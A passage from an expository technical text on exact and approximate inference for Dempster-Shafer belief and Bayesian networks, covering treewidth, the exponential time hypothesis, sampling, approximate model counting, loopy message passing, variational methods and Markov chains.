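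Theorists have also reduced the worst-case running time for formulas with short clauses. *New Algorithms for Parity-SAT and Its Bounded-Occurrence Versions* (Jain, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lists the best bounds. When every clause has two literals, weighted counting takes about $1.2377^n$ steps for *n* variables, ignoring polynomial factors. For 100 reports, with two reports excluding each state, that is about 1.8 billion steps, compared with about $10^{30}$ combinations. For clauses of any length, there is a bound of about $2^m$ steps for *m* clauses. Since each excluded state corresponds to one clause, this is another way to exploit a short list of states.

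### Whether low treewidth is necessary

Junction trees take time exponential in the treewidth. In *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2010), Johan Kwisthout, Hans Bodlaender and Linda van der Gaag proved that if the exponential time hypothesis holds, no algorithm that accepts arbitrary networks can perform inference in polynomial time when treewidth is unbounded. With yes-or-no variables, junction trees still take polynomial time if the treewidth grows only as the logarithm of the network's size. The acknowledgements in *A Sufficiently Fast Algorithm for Finding Close to Optimal Junction Trees* (2013) thank Seffi Naor for help in proving that going beyond this is unlikely to be possible.

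In October 2026, AI models refuted the hypothesis. An internal Claude model at Anthropic found the core of one refutation without human input. Shorter proofs soon followed, including an elementary one covered in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026).

The 2010 theorem is still valid as a conditional statement, but its condition is false, so it no longer gives any reason to believe that low treewidth is necessary. Szeider makes the same point about every lower bound that depends on the hypothesis. The barriers that Jain and colleagues describe for general formulas depend on a stronger version of the hypothesis, which is also false. Fortnow cautions on the blog Computational Complexity that the conclusions of such theorems may still be true.

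Part of the conclusion about treewidth holds under weaker assumptions. We can turn a formula with *k* variables and three literals per clause into a network, then add unconnected binary variables until the network has *n* variables. Its treewidth is at most about *k*. If *k* is around $n^{0.1}$, an inference algorithm that takes polynomial time in *n* also takes polynomial time in *k*, so it would solve a #P-complete problem efficiently. Therefore, no general polynomial-time method exists for networks whose treewidth grows this fast unless #P equals FP.

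The exponential time hypothesis was needed when *k* grows more slowly. If *k* is $(\log n)^2$, an algorithm that runs in polynomial time in *n* takes time $2^{O(\sqrt{k})}$. The hypothesis ruled out algorithms that fast, but the assumption that #P differs from FP does not. The new algorithms are far too slow to settle whether such algorithms exist, because OpenAI's exponent, $k\log\log k/\sqrt{\log k}$, is only slightly smaller than *k*.

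Theorists could replace the hypothesis with a weaker one, that 3-SAT needs time $2^{n^{\delta}}$ for some constant δ above zero. Fortnow notes that subexponential algorithms for all of NP would require a 3-SAT algorithm that beats this bound for every δ above zero, and that OpenAI's algorithm falls far short of that. Under the weaker hypothesis, the same argument rules out a general polynomial-time method for networks with treewidth $(\log n)^c$ when *c* is larger than 1/δ. Low treewidth would still be necessary, but the threshold for "low" would be less precise.

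Exact counting has become faster in theory, but belief computations gain less than the new bound suggests. OpenAI's bound holds for a fixed clause length, but a state that many reports exclude produces a long clause. Splitting that clause into short ones adds roughly one variable for each report that excludes the state. Certainties other than 50% add more variables, about one for each binary digit. With 100 reports that each exclude half of 50 states, the formula grows from 100 variables to about 2,600, not counting those added for binary digits. An algorithm whose running time is only slightly subexponential in the number of variables may well be slower on that larger formula than trying all $2^{100}$ combinations.

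The #P-completeness of belief computation never depended on the exponential time hypothesis. Orponen's and Valiant's reductions use only polynomial-time translations between problems.

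## Approximating the value with a guaranteed error

An agent that accepts an approximate degree of belief can often avoid the exponential sum, even if its evidence has no helpful structure. The guarantee it can get depends on how it measures the error. An additive error of 0.01 means that the estimate differs from the true value by at most 0.01, while a relative error of 10% means that it differs by at most 10% of the true value.

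The distinction between additive and relative error matters most for rare disasters. Suppose that shutting down a chemical plant costs $1 million and an explosion would cost $100 billion. The operator should shut the plant down if the probability of an explosion is above one in 100,000. An estimate of 0 with an additive error of 0.01 doesn't help, because the true probability could be one in a million, which is low enough to keep running, or one in a thousand, which is far too high. If the true probability is one in a million, an estimate with a relative error of 10% lies between 0.9 and 1.1 in a million, so the operator can tell that the plant should keep running.

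Since no probability is above 1, a relative error of 10% implies an additive error of at most 0.1, but the reverse does not hold. The operator also has to estimate the probability of the explosion. For that purpose, an estimate of the probability of safety with a relative error of 1% is as uninformative as one with an additive error of 0.01.

### Sampling combinations of reports

Wilson (2013), in *A Monte-Carlo Algorithm for Dempster-Shafer Belief*, estimates beliefs under Dempster's rule by drawing combinations of reports at random. Each draw has four steps:

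1. For each report, decide at random whether it is sound, using its certainty as the probability.
2. Intersect the sets that the sound reports name.
3. If the intersection is empty, discard the draw and start again.
4. Otherwise, accept the draw and check whether the intersection lies inside the proposition *P*.

The proportion of accepted draws that pass the last check is an estimate of Bel(*P*). This works because belief under Dempster's rule is the probability that the sound reports imply *P*, given that they do not contradict each other. In the driverless car example, about 3,375 of 10,000 draws are contradictory. About 1,125 of the other 6,625 leave only pedestrian states open, so the estimate is about 0.17.

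Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of draws needed. The probability that the estimate from *N* accepted draws is off by more than ε is at most $2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$. For this to be 5% or less, *N* must be at least

$$\frac{\ln 40}{2\varepsilon^2},$$

which is about 18,450 when ε is 0.01. Wilson uses a slightly stricter standard, three standard deviations, which requires 22,500. Neither number depends on how many reports or states there are. With 100 reports and 50 states, a draw takes at most about 5,000 checks of whether a report's set contains a state, so 18,450 draws take about 92 million, less than a second's work for a modern computer. Higher precision is expensive, however, because an error ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many draws.

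Wilson tested the algorithm on a 1980s workstation, with 50 reports, 50 states and a conflict of 0.5. The algorithm took 25 seconds to accept 1,000 draws, enough for an error of about 0.05. Wilson estimated that a method that calculates the mass of every set would have taken at least 3,000 years on the same machine.

The algorithm also works when there are too many states to list. The agent can randomly draw which reports are sound, then use a theorem prover to check whether their contents are consistent and whether they imply *P*. Each draw then takes roughly as much computation as a proof. If the agent gives up on proofs of *P* that take too long and counts them as failures, the result estimates a lower bound on the belief. In a junction tree, each draw passes single sets between clusters instead of whole belief functions, which could involve billions of sets.

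Conflict is the main weakness. A draw survives the third step with probability 1 − κ, so the expected total number of draws is *N*/(1 − κ). Suppose that several witnesses support a claim and the same number support its negation, each with a certainty of 0.5. The draws that the agent needs for an error of 0.01 are:

| Witnesses on each side | Conflict κ | Expected number of draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 24,600 |
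| 5 | 0.94 | 300,000 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 9.5 million |
| 20 | 0.999998 | 9.7 billion |

Wilson does not consider this a serious problem, because extreme conflict usually suggests that Dempster's rule does not apply to the evidence. But conflict can also accumulate from many weak disagreements. If 50 witnesses support a claim and 50 oppose it, each with a certainty of only 0.1, the conflict is 0.99.

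### Sampling without contradictions

Richard Karp and Michael Luby published a method in 1983 that avoids these discarded draws. Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi credit them in *Approximate Model Counting* with the first efficient way to approximate the number of solutions of a formula in disjunctive form with a guaranteed relative error. Counting these solutions exactly is #P-complete.

Take the earlier formula "(*x*₁ and *x*₂) or (*x*₂ and *x*₃) or (*x*₁ and *x*₃)", whose variables are true with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The weights of its terms add up to 0.99, which is too high because the terms overlap. The Karp-Luby method corrects for this by sampling:

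1. Choose a term with probability proportional to its weight.
2. Make that term true and draw the other variables at random.
3. Count the terms that are now true. If there are *c* of them, record 1/*c*.

The average record, multiplied by the sum of the weights, estimates the probability of the formula. In this example, the record is 1/3 in the draws where all three variables are true, about 49% of them, and 1 in the rest. The average is about 0.673, and multiplying it by 0.99, the sum of the weights, gives the correct value, 0.666.

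Every draw satisfies the formula, even when the formula is very improbable. If the formula has *m* terms, the value recorded for each draw is at least 1/*m*, so the average is never too small to estimate. By Chebyshev's inequality, (*m* − 1)/(ε²δ) draws are enough for a relative error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

The method also works for Dempster's rule. A state remains open if every report that excludes it is unsound, and the evidence is consistent if at least one state remains open. So "the evidence is consistent" is a disjunctive formula with one term for each state. The agent chooses a state with probability proportional to its plausibility before rescaling, makes all the reports that exclude it unsound, and draws the others as usual. It then weights the draw by 1 divided by the number of open states. The belief in *P* is approximately the share of the total weight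 from draws whose open states all lie inside *P*.

No draw is contradictory. With 50 states, 98,000 draws are enough to estimate 1 − κ with a relative error of 10% and 95% confidence, regardless of the degree of conflict. For Zadeh's two doctors, every draw selects the brain tumour, while Wilson's algorithm would discard 9,999 draws out of 10,000.

This approach approximates the plausibility of any proposition *P* with a guaranteed relative error, because "some state in *P* remains open" is also a disjunctive formula. The belief in *P* is 1 minus the plausibility of its negation, so the guarantee for belief is only an additive error. An agent that watches for a rare disaster can therefore estimate the disaster's plausibility with a guaranteed relative error, but not the degree of belief in the disaster. Plausibility may be the better quantity for a cautious agent, since it measures how far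 the evidence falls short of ruling the disaster out.

### Posteriors in Bayesian networks

To sample from a Bayesian network, the agent draws each variable after its parents and discards the draws that don't match its observations. In the network with a camera alarm and a radar alarm, both alarms fire with probability 0.09, so it takes about 205,000 draws to accept 18,450. The joint probability of the observations can shrink exponentially as their number grows.

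The Karp-Luby method needs a list of states, but a network can describe exponentially many states without listing them. Dagum and Luby (1993) proved in *Approximating probabilistic inference in Bayesian belief networks is NP-hard* that no general method for these networks can efficiently guarantee any additive error below 1/2 unless P equals NP. An agent that always answers 0.5 already has an error of at most 1/2, so improving on that guarantee is intractable in the worst case.

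According to Kwisthout's *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, a single observation is enough for the proof. To see how, suppose a network has an output node that is true when a formula with 20 variables is true. Add an independent event *R* with probability $2^{-40}$, and let the agent learn that either the formula or *R* is true. If the formula has no solution, the posterior probability that it is true is 0. If it has even one solution, its prior is at least $2^{-20}$, about a million times the probability of *R*, so its posterior is at least 0.999999. An estimate within 0.49 of the posterior would therefore reveal whether the formula has a solution.

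The construction relies on an extremely improbable event. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference*, showed that efficient approximation is possible in networks without conditional probabilities close to 0. Their algorithm is a variant of likelihood weighting, which fixes the observed variables at their observed values, draws the others, and weights each draw by the probability of the observations given their parents, without discarding any draws. With the two alarms, a draw with a pedestrian has weight 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and a draw without one has weight 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. A pedestrian appears in a tenth of the draws, so those draws have 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.018) = 0.8 of the total weight.

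The number of draws depends on how unequal the weights can be. The camera alarm is 4.5 times as likely to fire with a pedestrian as without, and the radar alarm 8 times, so the weights differ by a factor of 36. Ten observations like the radar alarm could produce a factor of $8^{10}$, about a billion. Kwisthout therefore lists the result as efficient only when the number of observations is also limited. Without that limit, approximation is NP-hard again even if every probability is moderate, because many weak observations can combine into strong evidence. If 100 sensors are each 1.5 times as likely to fire when the formula is true as when it is false, and all of them fire, they multiply the odds on the formula by about $4\times10^{17}$.

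All these guarantees hold only with high probability, because random draws can be unrepresentative. Dagum and Luby also give a deterministic version, which takes time $2^{(\log n)^d}$, where *d* grows with the length of the longest path in the network. With logarithms to base 2, *n* = 1,000 and *d* = 3, that is about $2^{990}$ steps.

When there are no observations and each variable has at most *d* parents, random bits that are independent only in groups of *d* can still give the wrong answer. Kwisthout's argument that a fast deterministic method exists in this case fails because it assumes such bits are enough. For a counterexample with *d* = 2, let *x* and *y* be fair coin flips, and let *z* be heads when exactly one of them is. Any two of the three are independent, but the number of heads is always even. A network with only two parents per node can check whether three coins show an even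 number of heads. The probability is 1/2 for independent coins, but an agent that used *x*, *y* and *z* as its random bits would compute 1.

### Counting with a satisfiability solver

Rejection sampling is wasteful because it draws from all cases and discards those the evidence rules out. Drawing only from the remaining cases would avoid this waste, but in 1986 Mark Jerrum, Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani proved that this is about as hard as approximate counting, since an efficient method for either task gives one for the other.

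The formula (*x* or *y*) and (not-*x* or *z*) shows how an agent can count solutions by sampling them, and sample them by counting. An agent that can draw solutions at random finds that *x* is true in half of them. It fixes *x* as true and draws again. Now *z* is always true, and *y* is true half the time. Fixing *y* as true too leaves one solution, which is 1/2 × 1/2 of the total, so the formula has four solutions. Conversely, an agent that can count solutions can draw one by setting *x* to true with probability 2/4 and then choosing the other variables the same way. If the counts are approximate, the errors multiply from one variable to the next, so each step has to be more precise than the final answer.

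Chakraborty and colleagues point out that, in practice, the best samplers already use an approximate counter internally. The counters use satisfiability solvers, programs that search for a solution to a formula and often find one quickly on large inputs, even though the problem is NP-complete. The leading approach, used in programs such as ApproxMC, takes a small random sample of known proportion from a huge set of solutions.

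It does this with random parity constraints. Each constraint takes a random selection of the variables and requires the number of true ones to be even, or odd, with equal probability. Any given solution satisfies such a constraint with probability 1/2, so each constraint removes about half of the solutions. The algorithm is:

1. Add random parity constraints to the formula until few enough solutions remain to list.
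2. Let the solver find them one at a time, forbidding each solution after finding it.
3. Multiply their number by 2 for each constraint added.
4. Repeat with new constraints and take the median of the results.

Suppose a formula has $2^{40}$ solutions, about 1.10 trillion. After 34 constraints, about 64 should remain. If the solver finds 61, the estimate is 61 × $2^{34}$, or about 1.05 trillion. Any two solutions survive independently of each other, so the standard deviation of the number of survivors is below √64 = 8, or about 12% of the expected number. To halve the relative error, the agent has to stop adding constraints earlier, when about four times as many solutions are left.

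A second way to improve precision is to count several copies of the formula at once. If the formula has *M* solutions, eight copies with separate variables have $M^8$. Taking the eighth root of an estimate that is within a factor of 2 gives an estimate of *M* within a factor of 1.1. The combined formula is eight times as long, though, and solvers are very sensitive to length.

Finding the right number of constraints takes little computation if each new set extends the previous one, because the number of remaining solutions can then only fall. In one version of the algorithm, a single round has at most a 0.36 probability of giving an estimate outside the permitted range, and taking the median of enough rounds makes the chance of failure as small as desired. Chakraborty and colleagues report that by 2019 the best counters could handle formulas with half a million variables in under two hours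 on one high-end computing node. Each estimate had at least a 99% probability of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true count.

Long parity constraints slow the solver down, so it helps to restrict them to a few variables that determine all the others. In the earlier example, splitting long clauses into short ones increased the number of variables from 100 to about 2,600. If the new variables are defined in terms of the original 100, each constraint needs only about 50 variables instead of 1,300.

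Reports with certainties other than 50% need a few extra coin variables. For example, a certainty of 75% becomes "this report is sound unless two coins both come up tails".

A belief also requires two counts, one for the consistent combinations and one for those that also imply *P*. The exact method finds the second by subtracting the conflict κ from *W*(*P*), the total weight of the combinations that exclude everything outside *P*. This doesn't work with approximate values. If *W*(*P*) is 0.500001 and κ is 0.5, a 1% error in either number is far larger than the difference between them. The agent should instead add to the formula the condition that some state in *P* remains open, and count the result directly. Dividing this count by the count of consistent combinations then gives the belief with a bounded relative error, even if the belief is tiny and the conflict is close to 1. The same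 method covers Bayesian posteriors with very improbable observations. It guarantees accuracy but not speed, since the solver may take exponentially long on some formulas.

### Which relaxations make the problem easier

Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2019), in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations*, compared different ways of relaxing the demand for an exact count. They treated a relaxation as useful if a randomised algorithm could meet it in polynomial time with the help of a satisfiability solver, counting each call to the solver as one step. For formulas with *n* variables, the position is:

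| Demand | What is enough to meet it |
|---|---|
| Exact count | A #P oracle |
| Count within $2^{n/2-2}$ solutions | A #P oracle |
| Count within 1% of all $2^n$ assignments, with high probability | Random sampling |
| Relative error, always | A solver for "there is a *w* such that, for every *v*" questions |
| Relative error, with high probability | A satisfiability solver |
| Whether the count exceeds *c*, with high probability | A #P oracle |
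| Whether the count is at least *c* or at most *c*/4, with high probability | A satisfiability solver |

The second row is surprising, and its proof recovers an exact count from an estimate with an additive error. For example, the formula (*x* or *y*) and (not-*x* or *z*) has four solutions. Adding a variable *u* and requiring the formula to hold only when *u* is true gives 4 solutions with *u* true and 8 with *u* false, or 12 in total. Two copies with separate variables have 12² = 144 solutions. The neighbouring squares are 121 and 169, so the square root of any number from 140 to 148 rounds to 12. An estimate of 144 with an error of up to 4 is therefore enough to recover the 12, and subtracting 8 gives the original count of 4.

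An agent that accepts an error of 0.01 in the proportion of assignments that are solutions can estimate that proportion by random sampling, as the third row indicates. In *Approximate Model Counting*, Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that additive approximation does not simplify counting in the worst case. This is misleading for degrees of belief because the theorem is about extremely small errors. With 100 variables, $2^{48}$ solutions are about $2\times10^{-16}$ of all assignments.

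Chakraborty and colleagues propose the method in the last row for agents that only compare a probability with a threshold. Exact threshold questions are hard when the count is close to the threshold, so the method allows any answer when the number of solutions lies between *c*/4 and *c*. If *c* is 1,024, for example, the agent adds ten random parity constraints and uses the solver to check whether any solution remains. At least one remains with probability above 1/2 if the formula has at least 1,024 solutions, and with probability at most 1/4 if it has at most 256.

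Chakraborty and colleagues repeat the test and take a majority vote, but the higher probability may be barely above 1/2, so a cut-off of 3/8 is safer. With that cut-off, about 100 repetitions give 95% confidence, however many variables there are. This method could be used for an alarm that must sound when the probability of a disaster is above one in 100,000 and stay silent when it is below one in 400,000.

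### Where relative approximation becomes hard

Without a satisfiability solver, relative approximation is intractable in general, because an estimate with any relative error shows whether the true value is zero. This argument does not apply when each source reports a single set with a certainty of 50%, because the corresponding formula has no negations and so always has a solution. But Roth found that even approximate counting is intractable for most of the restricted languages he studied.

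One reason is that duplicating reports magnifies differences. In the reduction from formulas to evidence, suppose each state other than \* has exactly two sources that exclude it. The sources are then the nodes of a graph, and each of these states is an edge joining the two sources that exclude it. The sound reports leave only \* open exactly when their sources form a vertex cover, meaning that every edge touches at least one of them. The sources of the unsound reports then form an independent set, a set of nodes with no edge between any two of them.

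The next step is to replace each source with *m* copies and join each copy to every copy of the source's neighbours. Each independent set of *k* nodes becomes $(2^m-1)^k$ independent sets. For large *m*, the largest independent sets in the original graph contribute almost all of the total, so even a rough estimate of the total is enough to determine their size. This also gives the size of the smallest vertex cover, which is NP-hard to find.

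These copies make each source exclude a very large number of states. If each source excludes only a few, theorems about independent sets give a sharp boundary between tractable and intractable cases. Dror Weitz proved in 2006 that relative approximation takes polynomial time when no node has more than five edges. Allan Sly in 2010, and then Sly with Nike Sun, proved that it is intractable from six edges on unless NP equals RP. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast randomised algorithm can solve with no false "yes" and at most a 50% chance of a false "no". By the reduction, if every state except \* is excluded by exactly two sources, each 50% certain, an agent can efficiently approximate its belief in {\*} when each source excludes at most five states, but not when sources may exclude six, unless NP equals RP.

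Exact computation is already #P-hard when each source excludes at most three states, so approximation is useful when that limit is three, four or five. Weitz's algorithm calculates the probability that one report is unsound, fixes that report as sound, and moves to the next, much like the step from sampling to counting. Each probability depends on the neighbouring reports, which depend on their own neighbours, and so on. The algorithm can ignore distant reports below the boundary, because their influence decays exponentially with distance, but above it they can still matter.

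The boundary also depends on how certain the sources are. If every source has certainty *p* and excludes at most *D* states, with *D* at least 3, Weitz's condition for efficient approximation is

$$\frac{1-p}{p}<\frac{(D-1)^{D-1}}{(D-2)^{D}}.$$

Approximation is intractable when the left side is larger than the right, again unless NP equals RP. This gives the following minimum certainties:

| States excluded by each source, at most | Certainty needed for efficient approximation |
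|---|---|
| 3 | above 0.20 |
| 4 | above 0.37 |
| 5 | above 0.49 |
| 6 | above 0.57 |
| 10 | above 0.73 |
| 20 | above 0.87 |

Reliable sources can exclude many states without making approximation hard, but sources with a certainty of 0.1 can make it hard even when each excludes only three states. Unreliable reports are harder to handle because many are unsound at once, and each unsound report forces its neighbours to be sound.

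The hard cases involve very small beliefs. If each of 100 sources is 50% certain and excludes exactly six states, the belief in {\*} is below $10^{-12}$. Estimating this belief as zero gives a negligible additive error, so the boundary matters only to agents that need to distinguish between tiny probabilities.

### Approximate counting from faster satisfiability algorithms

These hardness results assume that P differs from NP, or that NP differs from RP, so they do not depend on the refuted exponential time hypothesis. Dell and Lapinskas (2017) proved in *Fine-grained reductions from approximate counting to decision* that the hypothesis is false if and only if, for every fixed clause length and every δ above zero, a randomised algorithm can count solutions to within a relative error of ε in time proportional to $2^{\delta n}/\varepsilon^2$. Since the hypothesis is false, such algorithms exist.

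This adds nothing to the refutations, because the algorithms from Anthropic and OpenAI already count solutions exactly within the same kind of time bound.

The reduction would matter if someone found a much faster satisfiability algorithm that could not count solutions. Like ApproxMC, the reduction adds parity constraints and counts the solutions that remain. But a random parity constraint on *n* variables includes about *n*/2 of them, and rewriting it with short clauses takes a number of new variables proportional to *n*. With *n*/2 constraints, the formula would have around *n*² variables, and a subexponential algorithm could then take longer than an exhaustive search of the original formula. Dell and Lapinskas therefore use constraints of a fixed length. These divide the solutions less evenly, so they add up the counts from many random versions to compensate.

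To limit the increase in running time to a factor of $2^{0.1n}$, the theorem requires parity constraints with a fixed length of about 42,000 variables each. Writing one of these as ordinary clauses of the same length takes about $2^{42{,}000}$ clauses. That number stays constant as *n* grows, so the theorem holds, but no agent could use the method. Practical counters avoid this problem by using solvers that handle parity constraints directly.

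Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory, so older bounds are more informative for inputs of realistic size. Dell and Lapinskas list the best bounds at the time for 3-SAT with $n$ variables: about $1.308^n$ steps to decide whether a solution exists, $1.515^n$ to count solutions with a relative error of 50%, and $1.642^n$ to count them exactly. For 100 variables, these come to about $5\times10^{11}$, $10^{18}$ and $3\times10^{21}$ steps, ignoring smaller factors.

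## Fast approximations without a guarantee

Methods with a proven error bound can still be too slow to meet a deadline. The solver inside an approximate counter may stall, and likelihood weighting may need billions of samples when there are many observations. An agent that must answer in time can use faster methods, which are often accurate but give no useful bound on the error in advance. It then matters whether the agent can tell a bad answer from a good one.

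### Simplifying a belief function

Cuzzolin (2024), in *Reasoning with random sets*, defends Dempster-Shafer theory against the charge that it is impractical, partly on the grounds that an agent need not assign mass to every subset. But each use of Dempster's rule can multiply the number of sets that carry mass. An agent can limit this growth by simplifying the mass function after each combination.

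*Approximations for Decision Making in the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (Bauer, 1996) illustrates four ways of doing this on an example with five states, *a* to *e*. The masses are 0.5 on {*a*, *b*}, 0.3 on {*a*, *c*, *d*}, 0.1 on {*c*}, 0.05 on {*c*, *d*} and 0.05 on {*d*, *e*}.

- Tessem's k-l-x method keeps the heaviest sets and rescales their masses. It keeps between *k* and *l* sets, and within those limits it stops once the weight left out is at most *x*. With *k* = 2, *l* = 3 and *x* = 0.1, it drops the last two sets and divides the other masses by 0.9.
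- Summarisation keeps the heaviest sets and moves all the remaining mass to the union of the others. Here 0.2 goes to {*c*, *d*, *e*}.
- Bauer's D1 algorithm shares the small masses among the larger sets it keeps. The masses of {*c*} and {*c*, *d*} go to {*a*, *c*, *d*}, and so does half the mass of {*d*, *e*}, because the two sets share only *d*. The other half goes to the set of all states.
- Voorbraak's Bayesian approximation adds up, for each state, the masses of the sets that contain it, and rescales the totals to sum to 1. The result is an ordinary probability distribution, with about 0.36 on *a* and 0.02 on *e*.

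The differences look minor until the agent receives surprising evidence. Suppose a new report names {*e*} with certainty 0.9.

| Method | Belief in *e* | Plausibility of *e* |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| k-l-x | 0 | 0 |
| Summarisation | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| D1 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Bayesian approximation | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The new report contradicts most of the earlier evidence, so Dempster's rule magnifies the small remaining weight about sevenfold, along with any error in it. The k-l-x method has dropped the only set that contained *e*, and no later report with a certainty below 1 can restore that state. Zadeh's example of the two doctors shows the same sensitivity to whether a mass is small or zero.

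An agent using the k-l-x method can detect this danger. If it drops a total weight *x*, the error in any belief after a later combination is at most *x*/(1 − κ), where κ is the conflict that the agent computes in that combination. In the example, *x* is 0.1 and κ is 0.9, so the bound is 1, and the agent knows that its answer could be completely wrong.

Another option is to compute a lower and an upper bound on the true value. An outer approximation moves mass only to sets that contain the original set, as summarisation does, so it never raises a belief. An inner approximation moves mass only to subsets of the original set, so it never lowers a belief. In the example, moving the masses of {*a*, *c*, *d*} and {*c*, *d*} to {*c*} gives an inner approximation. The belief in {*c*, *d*} is then 0.45, compared with a true value of 0.15 and an outer value of 0.

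Rescaling can make the bounds invalid. After the report about *e*, summarisation should give a lower bound on the belief, but it gives 0.64, twice the true value. The agent can fix this by separately bounding the total consistent weight and the part of it that leaves some state other than *e* open, and only then rescaling. The total lies between 0.145 and 0.28, and the part is 0.1 in both versions, so the belief lies between 0.31 and 0.64. The agent doesn't know how wide this range will be until it has done the calculation.

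D1 does not give an outer approximation, since it raises the belief in {*a*, *c*, *d*} from 0.45 to 0.475. Bauer describes D1 as conservative because it moves mass only to larger sets, but a larger set need not contain the smaller one, as {*a*, *c*, *d*} does not contain {*d*, *e*}.

To see how simplification affects decisions, Bauer generated random mass functions on 32 states, each with mass on eight sets. Bauer tested each simplification method in more than 1,000 runs, combining the functions five times with Dempster's rule and simplifying after each combination. Without simplification, the final result had about 1,600 sets on average. Bauer converted each result to probabilities by dividing every set's mass equally among its states, then checked where the most probable state after simplification ranked in the exact calculation.

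The k-l-x method with *x* = 0.01 made the best choices, but it kept 440 sets on average and 1,849 in one case. Among the methods that kept about 30 sets or fewer, D1 was best for the first few combinations. The Bayesian approximation was slightly better after the fourth or fifth, when the evidence had mostly narrowed to single states. D1 chose fairly well even with only eight sets. Summarisation did worst for the number of sets it kept.

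Another advantage of the Bayesian approximation is that simplifying before a combination gives the same result as simplifying afterwards, so an agent can simplify each report as it arrives without compounding the error. However, the approximation loses the distinction between belief and plausibility.

Bauer's test suits an agent that picks the most likely of several alternatives. It is less informative about an agent that must react to an unlikely disaster, because dropping a set with a mass of 0.01 rarely changes which state ranks first.

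### Message passing on graphs with loops

Junction trees give exact posteriors because messages travel along a tree, so no piece of evidence can reach a cluster twice. Loopy message passing, also called loopy belief propagation, uses the same kind of messages on the original network and ignores its loops. The agent updates the messages until they stop changing. Each round needs only small tables, even if the treewidth is high.

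Suppose three camera lenses, A, B and C, share a casing. For each pair, a table gives weight 9 if the two lenses are in the same condition, wet or dry, and weight 1 if they differ. The only evidence is an observation that makes "wet" twice as likely as "dry" for lens A. The exact probability that A is wet is 2/3, because the tables are symmetric between wet and dry.

In loopy message passing, the observation about A travels around the triangle. A's message to B gives "wet" a probability of 0.63, B's message to C gives it 0.61, and C's message back to A gives it 0.59. The calculation at A counts this last message as independent evidence, although it derives entirely from the original observation. A second such message arrives from the other direction. Each gives "wet" odds of about 1.41 to 1, so together they raise the odds from 2 to about 4 (2 × 1.41 × 1.41) and the probability to 0.80. As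 the messages keep circulating, the probability settles at 0.87.

Yair Weiss proved in 2000 that with a single loop of yes-or-no variables, the computed probability is on the correct side of one half. This guarantee can fail when there are several loops. Suppose four lenses have the same table for every pair, and there are no observations. The exact probability that any lens is wet is 0.5. If all the messages start at exactly 0.5, they stay there, but even a tiny shift towards "wet" moves the computed probability to 0.998, and a tiny shift towards "dry" moves it to 0.002.

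Rerunning the method with different starting messages would reveal the second failure, because the answers would disagree, but not the first, because every start in the triangle leads to 0.87. Sometimes the messages never settle, which is easy to notice. In experiments from 1999, Kevin Murphy, Weiss and Michael Jordan found that the method usually approximated the exact posteriors well when it converged, but that it oscillated on a large medical network.

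Long loops cause much smaller errors. In a loop of 20 lenses with the same tables, the echo is so weak by the time it returns that the answer for A is 0.67, correct to two decimal places. Some of the most successful error-correcting codes rely on loopy message passing, and their designers avoid short loops.

### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces the sum over hidden states with an optimisation problem. The agent chooses a family of simple distributions, such as those in which all variables are independent, and looks for the member *q* closest to the posterior. It usually measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(*q*(*h*)/*P*(*h* | *e*)) over hidden states *h* drawn from *q*. The agent does not know the posterior, but it can use the identity

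$$\log P(e)=\sum_h q(h)\log\frac{P(h,e)}{q(h)}+\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid e)\big)$$

The left side does not depend on *q*, so maximizing the first term on the right minimizes the divergence. Computing that term requires only *P*(*h*, *e*), which is a product of table entries. When *q* treats the variables as independent, taking logarithms splits the term into small sums.

Suppose two lenses are each wet with probability 0.5 and are in the same condition with probability 0.9. Both wet and both dry then have probability 0.45 each, and the two mixed states have 0.05 each. The best approximations that treat the lenses as independent give both lenses a 0.75 probability of being wet, or both 0.25. Each of these has a divergence of 0.498, compared with 0.511 for giving both lenses the correct probability of 0.5. Which of the two wrong answers the agent ends up with depends on its starting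 point.

This happens because the divergence heavily penalises *q* for putting weight where the posterior has little, but hardly penalises it for missing places where the posterior has a lot. The approximation therefore tends to be too narrow. For two normally distributed quantities with a correlation of 0.9, the best independent approximation has the correct averages but only 19% of the true variance, so its error bars are less than half as long as they should be.

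Because the agent does not know log *P*(*e*), it cannot tell how much divergence remains after the optimisation. It can check the fit by drawing states from *q* and weighting each by *P*(*h*, *e*)/*q*(*h*). In the lens example with probabilities of 0.75, "both dry" appears in 6% of draws but carries 45% of the weight, which shows that *q* fits badly. But if *q* makes a region so improbable that no draw lands there, the weights do not show the poor fit in that region.

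### Markov chains stopped early

A Markov chain sampler moves through the states at random and records how often each proposition is true. In Gibbs sampling, a common version, the agent redraws one variable at a time from its probability distribution given the current values of all the others. If every state can eventually lead to every other, the recorded proportions converge to the posterior, but they may still be inaccurate when an agent with a deadline has to stop.

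Suppose two lenses are in the same condition with probability 0.9999, and wet and dry are equally likely. If both are wet, redrawing either one almost always gives "wet" again. The chain changes condition about once in 10,000 redraws, so a run of 1,000 redraws has about a 90% chance of staying in its starting condition. The estimated probability of "wet" is then near 0 or 1 instead of 0.5. Concentrations of probability such as "both wet" and "both dry" are called modes.

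Tests on a single run will not detect that the chain is stuck in one mode, because its samples are steady there. The standard precaution is to run several chains from different starting points and check whether the variation between them exceeds the variation within each. If random starts are equally likely to lead to either of two modes, four chains all begin in the same mode one time in eight. If a mode contains half the probability but only 5% of starting points lead to it, four chains all miss it 81% of the time. The chains then agree, so the diagnostic suggests that they have converged.

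Nayantara Bhatnagar, Andrej Bogdanov and Elchanan Mossel proved in 2011 that deciding whether a Markov chain has run for long enough is itself computationally hard in general.

### Training a network to infer

The methods described so far start again with each new body of evidence. Amortised inference does most of its computation once, by training a neural network to take evidence as input and output an approximate posterior. That computation is spread over all later queries, each of which takes a fixed and usually short time to answer.

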